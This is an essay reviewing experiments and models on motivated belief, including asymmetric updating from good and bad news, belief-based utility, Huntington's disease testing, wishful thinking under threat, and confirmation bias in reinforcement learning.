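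For every event, each student drew a token worth either $80 or nothing, which could pay out if the event occurred. The student then received three hints about whether it had. To explain how accurate the hints were, Coutts told students that each one came from a randomly chosen member of a group of three gremlins who knew the answer. Two of the gremlins always told the truth and one always lied.

The table applies the weights that Coutts estimated to a student who starts at 50%.

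| | Belief after one "yes" | Belief after one "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 33% |
| All events with $80 or self-image at stake | 60% | 37% |
| All events with nothing at stake | 60% | 36% |
| Own quiz result | 60% | 36% |
| Partner's quiz result | 62% | 38% |
| Result of rolling four dice | 57% | 35% |

Students changed their beliefs more after "no" than after "yes", the opposite of optimism, but they did this just as much when they had no reason to care about the answer. The asymmetry was larger for dice, which have no bearing on self-image, than for their own quiz results. It was clear for their own results and almost absent for a partner's, so if Coutts had compared only the two quiz questions, people would have seemed especially pessimistic about themselves.

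The cause may have been the mixture of hints. The events were unlikely, so 63% of the hints were "no", and students seemed to discount whichever answer they had heard less often. In the last round, students who had heard "no" twice and "yes" once gave a "yes" a weight of 0.31 and a "no" a weight of 0.97. Those who had heard "yes" twice and "no" once gave a "yes" a weight of 0.86 and a "no" a weight of 0.56. Coutts found this pattern only after seeing the data, and suggests that it might explain why experiments disagree. I think it explains the pessimistic results better than the optimistic ones, because good and bad hints were about equally common in the experiments by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues.

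Barron studied news about money that had no bearing on self-image. In laboratories in London and Berlin, 222 people judged which of two urns a computer had picked. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and five red. Participants knew the starting chance that each urn had been picked, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and then saw five draws. For some participants, both urns paid £0.10. For the rest, the mostly blue urn paid £10 and the mostly red one £0.10, so every blue ball drawn was good news.

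On average, participants came close to Bayes' rule whether or not they had £10 at stake, and those with money at stake gave blue balls no significantly greater weight than red ones. Barron also compared beliefs after the first draw, without assuming any formula. None of the 45 comparisons was significant, although about two would be expected by chance alone. There was also no sizeable group of optimists balanced out in the average by a group of pessimists.

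A cautious person might understate how likely she thinks the £10 urn is, so that she still earns something for accuracy if it turns out to be the other urn. This could hide real optimism. Barron therefore had participants report chances they already knew, such as 75%, under the same payments, and used their answers to correct for any understatement. The corrected beliefs showed no asymmetry either. Coutts dealt with the problem by paying students either for accuracy or for the event, never for both.

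In Barron's count of the economics literature, three papers found that people learned more from good news, three found that they learned more from bad news, and five, including Barron's own, found no difference. All three groups include experiments on beliefs about oneself. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, even for beliefs about oneself. By contrast, most psychologists who have published on the question report that people learn more from good news.

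### Good news about other people

Perhaps people are biased towards any conclusion that makes them feel better, and a ball drawn from an urn doesn't make them feel much. Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with topics that are emotional but have little to do with the participant, such as infant mortality and other people's happiness. For example, Thaler asked participants what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for at least five years.

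Participants gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true figure was either higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. Since they considered higher and lower equally likely, the message gave them no clue about which kind of source sent it. Anyone who trusted "higher" more than "lower" was influenced by something other than the evidence.

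On average, more than 1,500 participants rated good news as 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so there was no sign of bias. The same method did detect bias on other topics. Participants rated news as 5.3 points more likely to be true when it suited their political party, and 8.5 points more likely when it meant they had done better on the experiment's questions than they thought.

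Thaler concludes that the pleasure of a belief isn't enough to distort how people update. A belief may also need to be useful, for instance in persuading others or protecting a person's self-image. In a separate survey, most people predicted that the good news would make others happier, but not that it would systematically bias them.

But that survey collected predictions about happiness, and nobody measured how happy the participants in the main experiment felt. A better survival rate among unknown children may give much less pleasure than a high score of one's own. Kappes and colleagues did find an asymmetry when people estimated the risks of a friend or a generous stranger, so concern for others may matter more when it is for a particular person. Thaler's result rules out a general tendency to believe cheerful news, but it leaves open whether a stronger pleasure would have an effect.

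### What remains after a month

All these experiments measured beliefs soon after the news arrived. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) also measured them a month later. Positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs about their own performance. Negative feedback changed those beliefs at first, but the effect faded. Beliefs measured immediately and 15 minutes later showed no detectable difference, so the fading took longer than 15 minutes.

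People also remembered good feedback better than bad, which suggests that forgetting bad results was part of the cause. A person could therefore update correctly when the feedback arrived and still end up overconfident. The bias became weaker when Zimmermann gave participants an incentive to hold accurate beliefs. One interpretation is that people had been managing their memories to protect a pleasant belief, and stopped when the incentive gave them a reason to be accurate.

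Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, explains that the effect of payment doesn't establish that people forget intentionally, because those who stand to earn more may simply try harder to remember. Conlon's own experiment shows how a bias could arise without any intention to forget. Participants listed classes in which they had done well and others in which they had done badly. Conlon then randomly assigned them to chat with a language model about either three of their successes or three of their failures.

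A week later, participants remembered 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the others. Those who had talked about successes thought 62% of the classes on their original list were successes, while those who had talked about failures thought about 45% were. They had an incentive to be accurate, but they relied on what came to mind without correcting for the effect of the conversations.

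When Conlon offered a choice of topic, 45% of participants chose to discuss only successes and 10% chose only failures. Over half of those who chose successes said they liked thinking about them or wanted to avoid dwelling on failures. Almost no participants mentioned that the conversation might affect their memory. Conlon told half the participants beforehand that they would later earn money for accurate beliefs about the list, but this didn't change their choices.

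This is a plausible way for reward to bias belief without changing how people learn from news. Thinking about a success is pleasant, so people do it more often, and the success becomes easier to remember. The experiment's evidence that rehearsal affects belief is much stronger than its evidence for the role of pleasure. The latter rests on what participants chose and the reasons they gave, and some also chose successes because they expected a better conversation about them, which affected their pay.

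### What the missing bias for money implies

Barron's participants didn't give blue balls extra weight, even though each one made a ten-pound reward more likely, and Coutts found no effect with $80 at stake. These results count against the simplest reward account, on which the brain learns more from any news that promises a better outcome, including news about money. They don't count against the claim that reward trains people to look away, because the experimenters showed participants every hint.

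A defender of the simple account could reply that a higher learning rate for good outcomes might apply only when the outcomes actually arrive. The balls in Barron's experiment were only information, since nobody won or lost anything when one appeared and participants didn't find out which urn was correct until the end. But a statistic about cancer is also only information, so this reply would rule out using the life-event results as evidence for the same mechanism.

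Another reply is that beliefs about oneself give satisfaction for longer. A woman who decides that she is clever can enjoy the thought for years, while a belief about an urn is useless within the hour. Qiao cites a 2022 experiment by Drobner that fits this, in which participants updated optimistically when they didn't expect to learn the truth soon and neutrally when they did. Thaler's results complicate the reply. Participants saw the correct answers at the end of the session and still favoured news that flattered them or their party. The reply also gives up the simple account, because it explains the bias by the pleasure of holding a belief rather than by reward in general.

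Urns may also leave too little room for wishful thinking, since participants know exactly how informative a ball is. Qiao's participants instead had to judge whether a ball came from urn X or urn Y without knowing which of two carts the urn stood in, and the same ball could favour X in one cart and Y in the other. A Bayesian takes a weighted average of the two interpretations. But some people assume the urn stood in whichever cart fits the ball better and ignore the other, so a slight preference can switch them from one interpretation to the opposite one.

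When urn X paid more, participants' reported belief in it rose by 1.7 percentage points on average. It rose by 8.4 points among the roughly 17% whom Qiao classified as choosing a single interpretation, and by only 0.5 among those who averaged the two. So money can bias belief, at least for some people in some settings. The effect didn't grow significantly as the two interpretations became more evenly matched, although Qiao had expected it to. Other studies disagree about whether uncertainty increases bias. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when evidence was ambiguous, but Hu and Papadokonstantaki found that biased updating about oneself was strongest when people knew how accurate the feedback was, and absent when its accuracy was ambiguous.

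The bias for money might also take time to appear. Neither Barron nor Coutts asked participants a month later what they remembered, and Conlon cites research in which people overestimated their own past financial returns. An investor who enjoys going over his good trades could come to believe he has made more of them than he has. However, his returns also reflect on his skill, so this case doesn't cleanly separate money from self-image.

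Barron suggests an evolutionary reason for a difference between the two domains. Confidence in oneself may bring advantages, while excessive optimism about the outside world leads to harmful mistakes. People could also learn this difference within their lifetimes. Others often respond well to someone who is sure of his abilities, but they have little reason to admire him for being sure that an urn is mostly blue, and he may lose money if he bets on it. If so, people learn from reward which subjects to be biased about, and they needn't develop a bias about money. This account would still need to be reconciled with the result that Coutts's students showed no bias towards good news when given feedback on their own quiz scores.

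## Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

If people favour flattering news but not news about money, one explanation is that a flattering belief is itself a reward. A woman waiting two months to hear about a job has a more pleasant wait if she expects to get it, even if the job then goes to someone else. This is belief-based utility, and some economists have tried to calculate how far a person would benefit from distorting her beliefs.

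### Why a small distortion pays

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so overestimating the chance of them makes a person happier today. But people also act on what they believe, and distorted beliefs lead to worse decisions. In the model, a person can't enjoy expecting riches and also save in case they never arrive. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that give a person the highest average well-being over her life, counting both the anticipation and the outcomes.

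A simplified version fits on one line. Let p be the true probability that the woman gets the job, and q the probability she believes. She chooses q to maximise:

a × q − k × (q − p)²

The term a is the pleasure of anticipation, and k sets how much harm comes from acting on an error. If she is too hopeful, she may turn down another offer or rent a flat near the new office. The harm grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the harm.

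Raising q slightly adds pleasure at the rate a and adds cost at the rate 2k(q − p). She does best where these rates are equal, so a = 2k(q − p), which rearranges to:

q = p + a/(2k)

Suppose p = 0.4, a = 0.1 and k = 0.5. Then a/(2k) is 0.1, and her best belief is 0.5. Compared with believing the truth, she gains 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in pleasure and loses 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 through worse decisions. The table compares this with other beliefs she could hold.

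| Belief (true chance 0.40) | Extra pleasure | Cost of error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00095 |
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.015 |

If she believes her chances are 41% instead of 40%, the pleasure she gains is twenty times as large as the loss from a slightly worse plan. An accurate belief leads to the best plan, but at 41% she will still send off nearly as many other applications as she would at 40%, and a plan that close to the best one is almost as good. Her pleasure, though, rises steadily from the first percentage point. Some distortion is therefore worth having as long as anticipation gives any pleasure at all.

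This result depends on small errors doing almost no harm. If every percentage point of error did her a fixed amount of harm that outweighed the pleasure it brought, she would do best to believe the truth. When the decision is yes-or-no, a slight distortion does no harm unless it changes her choice. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people can believe anything except the impossible. For instance, a person can be sure that her lottery number will win, but only if she has bought a ticket. They accept that real beliefs may face tighter limits.

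Because what is pleasant to expect depends on what a person has staked, the model doesn't predict optimism about everything. In one example, identical investors trade an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of them believe the chance is 82%, and they buy the asset. The other 22% believe the chance is only 38%, bet against the asset, and look forward to its fall.

### Beliefs that people invest in

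The woman's hopes about the job will end when the letter arrives, but other pleasant beliefs can last for decades. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) list confidence in one's abilities, moral self-esteem and religious faith among beliefs that meet a psychological or practical need. They argue that people hold such beliefs partly because they value them, through a usually implicit trade-off.

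Bénabou and Tirole, in *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos*, treat these beliefs as assets. On their account, people are sometimes unsure of their own deepest values and infer them from their past choices. For example, a man who has given twenty years to the family farm has a strong stake in believing it was worth it. He might therefore turn down a good offer for the land, and later take his refusal as evidence of how much the farm means to him. The more he has put into the farm, the more he gains from seeing it as valuable, so he puts in still more. He may even refuse to hear a price, because considering one would threaten his fragile belief that the farm is priceless.

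The farmer's refusal to sell helps to produce his pleasant belief. The actions of the woman waiting for her letter are different, because in the optimal expectations model bad decisions are an unwanted side effect of such a belief.

*Why and When Beliefs Change* (2023) extends the idea to changes of mind. A belief's utility comes from the outcomes of holding it, which may be feelings or material gains and losses, and only some of these depend on whether the belief is accurate. People change a belief when a new one has more utility. The farmer might therefore decide that the farm was a mistake without learning anything new about farming, because he had moved to a town where nobody admired farmers. Almost any change of mind fits this description afterwards, so a researcher testing it has to measure or manipulate the benefits separately from the belief.

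Bénabou (2021), in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, makes the more testable claim that motivated beliefs resist evidence but, unlike fixed biases such as neglecting base rates, respond to costs, benefits and stakes. In the formula, the distortion should shrink as k rises and grow as a rises.

### Information as a reward in the brain

Bromberg-Martin and Sharot argue in *The value of beliefs* that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs much as it does to food or water. People and animals will give up part of a reward to find out early how large the rest will be, even when they can't change the amount. In monkeys, dopamine neurons respond to getting more or less information than expected much as they do to getting more or less water than expected. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks the value of different rewards, also respond to both but encode them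 differently. The brain could therefore raise the value of information when an animal is curious, just as it raises the value of water when the animal is thirsty.

This is good evidence that knowing something can be rewarding, but much weaker evidence that believing something false can be, since a monkey that wants to know the size of its next drink isn't deceiving itself. Wanting certainty might even lead people to more accurate beliefs. Brain scans of people are more relevant because they show that signals about upcoming information also depend on how likely it is to be good news. But these signals concern whether to look for information, and a person who looks only for good news may still interpret what they find correctly.

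Bromberg-Martin and Sharot also describe an experiment by Leong and colleagues in which participants judged whether a blend of two photographs was mostly a face or mostly a house. When participants had a financial reason to hope for a face, they more often judged the picture to be a face, and the parts of their visual system that respond to faces were more active. One possible cause is that they paid more attention to the features they hoped to see.

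### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disorder that usually appears around age 40 and causes death about twenty years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show with certainty whether they do. The laboratory charges $200 to $300 for the test.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and hadn't taken the genetic test when the study began. Over ten years, only about 7% took it. Clinicians regularly examined the others for early signs of the disease but didn't tell them the results. At each visit, participants also estimated their chance of carrying the mutation.

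People with few signs of the disease put their risk at about 40% on average, not far below the true 50%. But as signs accumulated and the true risk approached 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. Of the untested people who clinicians were at least 99% certain had the disease, 11% said there was no chance they carried the mutation.

Their behaviour matched what they said. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, and were also more likely to divorce or make major financial changes. Uncertain people behaved like those who knew they didn't carry it, although they might be expected to fall somewhere in between. For divorce and finances, this was true even of people whose symptoms put their risk above 90%.

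Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of the optimal expectations model. An untested person can believe that she is healthy and enjoy looking forward to a long life, but a positive result would end that. She may therefore avoid the test even if it is free. As her risk rises, she can expect to lose more by planning for the wrong future, so the test becomes more attractive. People with more signs of the disease did take it more often. When asked why they hadn't taken it, 60% of participants said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason, while only 20% said the same about the financial cost.

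Nobody can assign the fear of Huntington's disease at random, however, and the disease itself could explain some of the optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages brain circuits that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients underrate their own difficulties but can rate other people's accurately. In a study of people who knew from testing that they carried the mutation, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at onset. On the optimal expectations account, the test result should have left them unable to choose a comforting belief.

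Klinowski and Paulsen also found that the share of people who reported zero risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms, which contradicts the model. In the model, a person with a low risk believes she has no risk at all, and above some threshold she gives up that belief. The share reporting zero risk should therefore never rise as the true risk rises.

Oster and colleagues had considered whether confusion caused by the disease might explain the low estimates. They replied that people with mild signs also updated too little, and that confusion wouldn't consistently push estimates downwards. This is a good argument against general confusion, but people who fail to notice their own symptoms would consistently underestimate their risk. The people who denied any risk despite obvious symptoms are therefore poor evidence for motivated belief. The low testing rate is better evidence,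 because about half of those at risk don't carry the mutation, so the disease can't explain their choice. But a person could decline the test without deceiving herself, if she correctly believed that her risk was 50%.

### Waiting for an electric shock

In the laboratory, an experimenter can choose which answer is unwelcome. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed 60 people in Amsterdam a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and asked whether it tilted left or right. A painful but harmless shock could follow a right-tilting patch in some blocks of trials and a left-tilting patch in others. If the dangerous patch appeared, a shock followed one time in three, within eight seconds. The participants' answers did not affect the shocks, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy, so the best strategy was to report what they saw.

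Participants were right 72.3% of the time when the patch was safe and 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous. For the hardest patches, the gap was about 8 percentage points. The distortion in belief was small. On average, participants put the chance that they had seen the dangerous patch at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. But a general habit of answering "left" couldn't have caused this distortion, because the experimenters varied which tilt was dangerous.

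Three online experiments used losing money as the threat. The gap between safe and dangerous patterns ranged from about 4 to 17 points and was consistently wider when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

Engelmann and colleagues started with a model structured like the simple formula. In it, *a* is the dread of the shock or loss, and *k* combines the payment for accuracy with the mental effort of self-deception. The model predicts that people will deceive themselves more when the threat is greater and less when accuracy pays better. Brunnermeier and Parker expected something similar, and cited weather forecasters and bookmakers, who have good professional reasons to be accurate and are.

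Neither prediction held up well. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Raising the payment for accuracy from £0.10 to £8 left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.6 points for the low payment and 17.0 for the high one. Participants had noticed the higher payment, because they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. A defender of the model could say that mental effort makes up nearly all of k, so the payment hardly changes it. But then the model would no longer predict that people become more realistic when mistakes have worse consequences.

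In another of the online experiments, participants could get better evidence by making more effort. They had up to 40 seconds to judge whether a set of 100 dots was mostly red or mostly blue. Higher payments did reduce wishful thinking among people who said they sometimes counted the dots, but not among those who never counted. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. Participants chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that payment helps by giving people a reason to get better evidence, which makes self-deception harder. The payments in Zimmermann's memory experiment may have worked the same way.

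Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit but not beyond it. Clearer evidence lowers the limit. On this view, the woman waiting for her letter is as hopeful as the limit allows, without weighing the pleasure of hope against the cost of a flat she may not need.

A final experiment, with 600 people, helps to explain why studies of money have so often found no bias. Half the participants started with £16 and could lose 50p on each trial, while the others started with nothing and could gain 50p, so both groups faced the same range of earnings. The group facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while the group hoping for gains showed about 5 points in the opposite direction. The second group may have been hedging, since they would at least be paid for accuracy if they correctly said they hadn't seen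 the winning pattern. Barron's urns and Coutts's $80 prizes also involved gains. Relief from dread may therefore be a stronger motive than pleasant anticipation, though the formula treats them alike.

Bromberg-Martin and Sharot describe an apparently contrary result, in which a threatening environment made people learn more from bad news and removed their optimistic bias. The results may differ because bad news is useful when a person can do something about the danger. The participants waiting for a shock could not prevent it.

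### Who chooses the belief

In the formula, the woman starts from p and adds a little. It is hard to see how she could believe her chance is 50% if she knows it is 40%, and if she doesn't know her chance, she has nothing to add to. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that the process is hard-wired and subconscious, and that people don't know their beliefs may be biased. This ignorance is essential to the model, because if the woman believed 50% and knew how her mind had arrived at that figure, she could subtract ten points and recover the true one. Oster and colleagues add that "choosing" a belief needn't describe what happens psychologically. People may, for example, arrive at the belief by ignoring signs that contradict it.

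In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) compares belief formation to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if God exists. Rigoli suggests that people already form beliefs this way without knowing it. In his account, an unconscious process first estimates from the evidence how likely each hypothesis is. It then calculates the expected value of accepting each one, based on what the person would gain or lose if it were true and if it were false. The hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the conscious belief.

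Rigoli's example is Sally, whose friends ridicule people who worry about climate change. Suppose she unconsciously estimates from the evidence a 60% chance that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting this is worth 4 to her if it is true and 0 if it is false, for an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Rejecting it keeps her friends' admiration either way, so it is worth 6 if she is right and 3 if she is wrong, for an expected value of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2. Because rejecting it has the higher expected value, Sally sincerely believes that climate change is a hoax, even though she unconsciously thinks it is probably real.

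This explains how a person can choose without consciously knowing the truth, but it requires the mind to keep an accurate estimate that she can't report. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot mention an experiment in which people's eyes accurately followed subtle changes in a target's movement while their verbal reports of it were wrong. The brain can evidently hold more than one estimate of the same thing, but the experiment doesn't show that wishes decide which one becomes conscious.

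Rigoli's model also separates wanting something to be true from gaining by believing it. If Sally would simply be glad to live in a stable climate, she would benefit from one whatever she believed, so her wish doesn't favour either belief. Rigoli therefore predicts no general bias towards optimism. He expects people to lean towards whichever belief would do less harm if it were wrong, even if that belief is unpleasant. In a 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues, participants read about a child who picked apples in an orchard where some of the fruit was deadly. They gave higher estimates of the chance that the child would pick a poisonous apple when the father could still put up a fence after hearing their estimate. But a careful person might exaggerate the risk to make sure the fence went up, so the bias may be in what participants reported rather than in what they believed.

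The prediction also depends on which benefits count. If relief from dread is a benefit of believing that no shock is coming, the model does predict wishful thinking, which is what Engelmann and colleagues found. Rigoli has a similar problem with extreme rewards. He considers someone who would receive a billion dollars for believing that Putin is the president of the United States, and argues that she wouldn't believe it because any sum can be worth only so much to her. But she would get the money whether or not the belief was true, so accepting it would still have the higher value unless being right was worth just as much to her.

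None of these models requires learning. Brunnermeier and Parker's process could be entirely inherited. Rigoli includes a version of the learning rule, in which Sally adjusts the value of a belief after seeing how a friend reacts to it, but he doesn't test it. Engelmann and colleagues looked for changes during their experiments and found no consistent pattern. Wishful thinking seemed to weaken with repeated shocks, though not significantly, and it grew in one of the experiments with money. Receiving a shock or losing money had no effect on the trials that followed. An hour in a laboratory may be too short to change a habit people have had for decades.

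Learning, however, could produce such a belief without anyone choosing it. Suppose the woman's thoughts about her prospects vary a little from day to day, and the more hopeful ones feel better and so come back more often. If she also feels the costs of acting on them, her belief could drift towards the best value without any part of her mind knowing p. But the costs come later than the pleasure, so credit assignment will tend to miss some of them. If she registers only half of the costs, she will learn as if k were 0.25 and end up believing 60%, the point in the table where the cost cancels out the gain. If she registers even less, her optimism will leave her worse off than an accurate belief would. Optimal expectations can't leave her worse off in this way, because by definition they make a person better off on average.

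This difference matters for Huntington's disease. A person at risk can't learn by trial and error how harmful it is to plan for a healthy old age that never comes, because she finds out only once. If learning explains her optimism, she must have acquired the habit in smaller matters, where optimism brought relief quickly and often.

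## Learning from wins and losses in simple choice tasks

If people learn the habit of optimism in small matters, psychologists should be able to find it there. They have looked for it in experiments where people choose between two meaningless symbols that pay out a few cents or points. Participants experience each win or loss, whereas people who read about their risk of cancer, or watch balls come out of an urn, only receive information. The experimenter also sets the odds, so the true figure is known and clearly applies to the participant.

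### A choice between two symbols

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, had 50 people repeatedly choose between two abstract symbols. Each choice paid either €0.50 or nothing. Some symbols paid out 75% of the time and others 25%, and participants had to learn which were which by trial and error. There were four pairs of symbols, and each came up 24 times. In two of the pairs one symbol paid out more often, and in the other two both paid out equally often.

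To describe how people learned, the researchers gave each symbol a value, meaning the payout that the participant expects from it. They then used the learning rule with two learning rates instead of one:

if the prediction error is positive: new value = old value + α₊ × prediction error

if the prediction error is negative: new value = old value + α₋ × prediction error

Only the chosen symbol's value changes, because the participant doesn't see what the other one would have paid. Another formula uses the values to predict choices. The larger the gap between two values, the more often the person is expected to pick the higher one, and an extra number represents how randomly each person chooses. The researchers estimated the numbers that best fitted each participant's choices.

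On average, α₊ was 0.36 and α₋ was 0.22, so people learned more when a symbol did better than they expected than when it did worse. Another 35 people did a version in which they could lose €0.50 instead of winning nothing. Their average α₊ was 0.45 and their α₋ was 0.18, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on bad outcomes being mild.

These averages combine two patterns. In the first group, a single learning rate better described 25 participants, and unequal rates better described the other 25. The unbiased half had rates of 0.45 for winning and 0.41 for failing to win, while the biased half had rates of 0.27 and 0.04. The biased half therefore learned almost nothing from failing to win, rather than unusually much from winning. L-DOPA likewise weakened people's response to bad news about their own risks. Lefebvre and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates, because the biased participants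 also chose less randomly.

The bias also showed in what people chose. When both symbols in a pair paid only 25% of the time, biased participants picked their favourite on 73% of trials, compared with 62% for unbiased participants. They had formed a strong preference between two equally good symbols. This did them no harm, and when one symbol was better, both groups found it about equally often.

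The first group did the task in a brain scanner. Activity rose with the prediction error in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine, and in a region at the front of the brain that helps to track value. Both signals were stronger in the biased half of the group, and the striatum's signal was stronger in people whose learning rates were more unequal (a correlation of 0.43). This links the bias to the brain's reward system. But every win in this task was also a positive prediction error, so we can't tell from the scans whether the stronger signal reflected the surprise or just the money.

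Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that the good-news effect in beliefs about the future is one expression of a more basic asymmetry in learning from reward. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on the similarity between the two effects. Their participants did only the choice task, so we can't tell from the study whether the people who ignored losing symbols would also have ignored a bad statistic about burglary.

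### How unequal rates produce optimism

Suppose a symbol pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a woman currently values it at V. A win gives an error of 1 − V and raises her estimate by α₊(1 − V). A loss gives an error of −V and lowers it by α₋V. Her average change per trial is therefore:

p × α₊(1 − V) − (1 − p) × α₋V

Her estimate drifts until this average is zero, and after that it only fluctuates. Setting the expression to zero and solving for V gives her resting estimate:

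V = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

If the two rates are equal, they cancel and V equals p. Suppose instead that p = 0.5, α₊ = 0.3 and α₋ = 0.1. Then V is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75, so she expects to win three-quarters of the time even though she has won only half the time. At that point a win raises her estimate by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Because wins and losses are equally likely, these changes balance on average.

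Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, build on a 2013 result by Cazé and van der Meer, which is that the resting estimate depends only on the ratio of the two rates. This is easier to see in odds:

V / (1 − V) = (α₊ / α₋) × p / (1 − p)

With a rate three times higher for wins, the woman believes the odds of winning are three times what they are.

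| True chance of winning | Resting estimate (α₊ three times α₋) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 96% |

More experience doesn't make her estimate more accurate. Her symbol pays 0.25 less on average than she expects, and such errors would normally correct a biased forecast. But she gives disappointments a third of the weight she gives pleasant surprises, so her estimate stays where it is. This rule alone makes her optimistic, even if she has no wish to believe in the symbol.

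The distortion can be useful. If she has to choose between symbols that pay 10% and 20% of the time, she will come to value them at 25% and 43%. The gap grows from 10 points to 18, so she is less likely to pick the worse one through carelessness. Between symbols that pay 80% and 90% of the time, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, and she would do better with a higher learning rate for losses than for wins. Cazé and van der Meer found that, in general, whether optimism or pessimism earns more depends on how often the options pay.

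### Outcomes of the option not chosen

People might learn more from wins because they like good news, or because a win shows that they chose well. An experiment that shows only the chosen symbol's outcome can't separate these explanations. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) therefore used two versions of the task. Twenty people saw only the point they had won or lost, and they learned more from wins, as before. Another 20 also saw the point they would have won or lost with the other symbol.

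These participants again learned more about the symbol they had chosen when it did better than expected, but they learned more about the symbol they had rejected when it did worse than expected. Of the several models the researchers compared, the best had one learning rate for outcomes that supported the participant's choice and a lower one for outcomes that counted against it. It did better than either a model with one rate for good outcomes and another for bad ones or a model with four separate rates.

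Suppose a man values symbols A and B at 0.5 each. He learns at a rate of 0.3 from outcomes that support his choice and 0.1 from outcomes that don't. He picks A, which wins, while B loses. His value for A rises to 0.65 and B's falls to 0.35. He picks A again, and this time A loses and B wins. A falls only to 0.585 and B rises only to 0.415. Each symbol has now won once and lost once, but he still clearly prefers A. If he had learned at a rate of 0.2 throughout, he would now slightly prefer B, which won more recently.

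In one pair of symbols in the experiment, one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, and these win rates swapped after 12 trials. The more biased participants made fewer correct choices after the swap, because they had to unlearn their preference from the outcomes they were discounting.

In *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020) had participants choose freely on some trials and see the outcome of an outside agent's choice on others. The bias appeared only for free choices, whether the symbols paid well or badly. It was also the same whether people selected a symbol by pressing a button or by not pressing one, so it seems to be tied to the decision rather than the movement.

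People seem to favour evidence that they were right, which psychologists call confirmation bias. If they simply liked good news, they would learn more from wins than from losses even when they hadn't picked the symbol themselves, and they would give extra weight to wins for the symbol they rejected. They did neither. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, found something similar. After people committed themselves to a judgement, they gave more weight to evidence that agreed with it, much as if they were paying that evidence more attention.

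These results don't fully separate confirmation from liking, though. When the rejected symbol wins, the person who rejected it gets bad news, because she learns that she missed a point. Someone who learned less from unpleasant outcomes would therefore behave in the same way. The free-choice results rule out a simple liking for wins as the explanation, but they don't rule out enjoyment of having been right. Palminteri and colleagues speculate that the bias may support self-esteem and confidence.

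The importance of choice might also explain why Barron found no bias in the experiment with urns. A computer picked the urn, so a blue ball signalled £10 but didn't confirm a choice the participant had made. But choice can't explain every reported asymmetry in how people learn from good and bad news. People don't choose their own risk of Alzheimer's disease or a stranger's, and several experiments have found an asymmetry for both. Either those results have a different cause, or the critics of the life-event task are right about them.

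Confirmation bias can also keep a learner from correcting a mistake, but a moderate bias helped in simulations by Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz. The simulated learners saw the outcomes of both symbols and sometimes chose carelessly. Those with a moderate bias earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than those who kept an accurate running average, depending on how careless they were. One reason is that the bias exaggerated the difference between the symbols. In one simulation, the better symbol paid 65% of the time, but biased learners came to value it as if it paid about 80% of the time, so they picked it more reliably.

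With a stronger bias, some simulated learners settled on the worse symbol and stayed with it. Each of its wins counted for a lot, and its losses and the other symbol's wins counted for little. For a learner who always picks the symbol he values more, the danger starts when the ratio of the two rates exceeds:

√[(1/p₋ − 1) / (1/p₊ − 1)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the chances that the better and the worse symbol will pay. If these are 60% and 40%, the critical ratio is 1.5. If they are 80% and 20%, it is 4, so a larger mistake needs a larger bias to sustain it. A learner in this trap holds a false view and discounts the evidence against it, which looks a lot like self-deception, although he has no wish for the worse symbol to be the better one.

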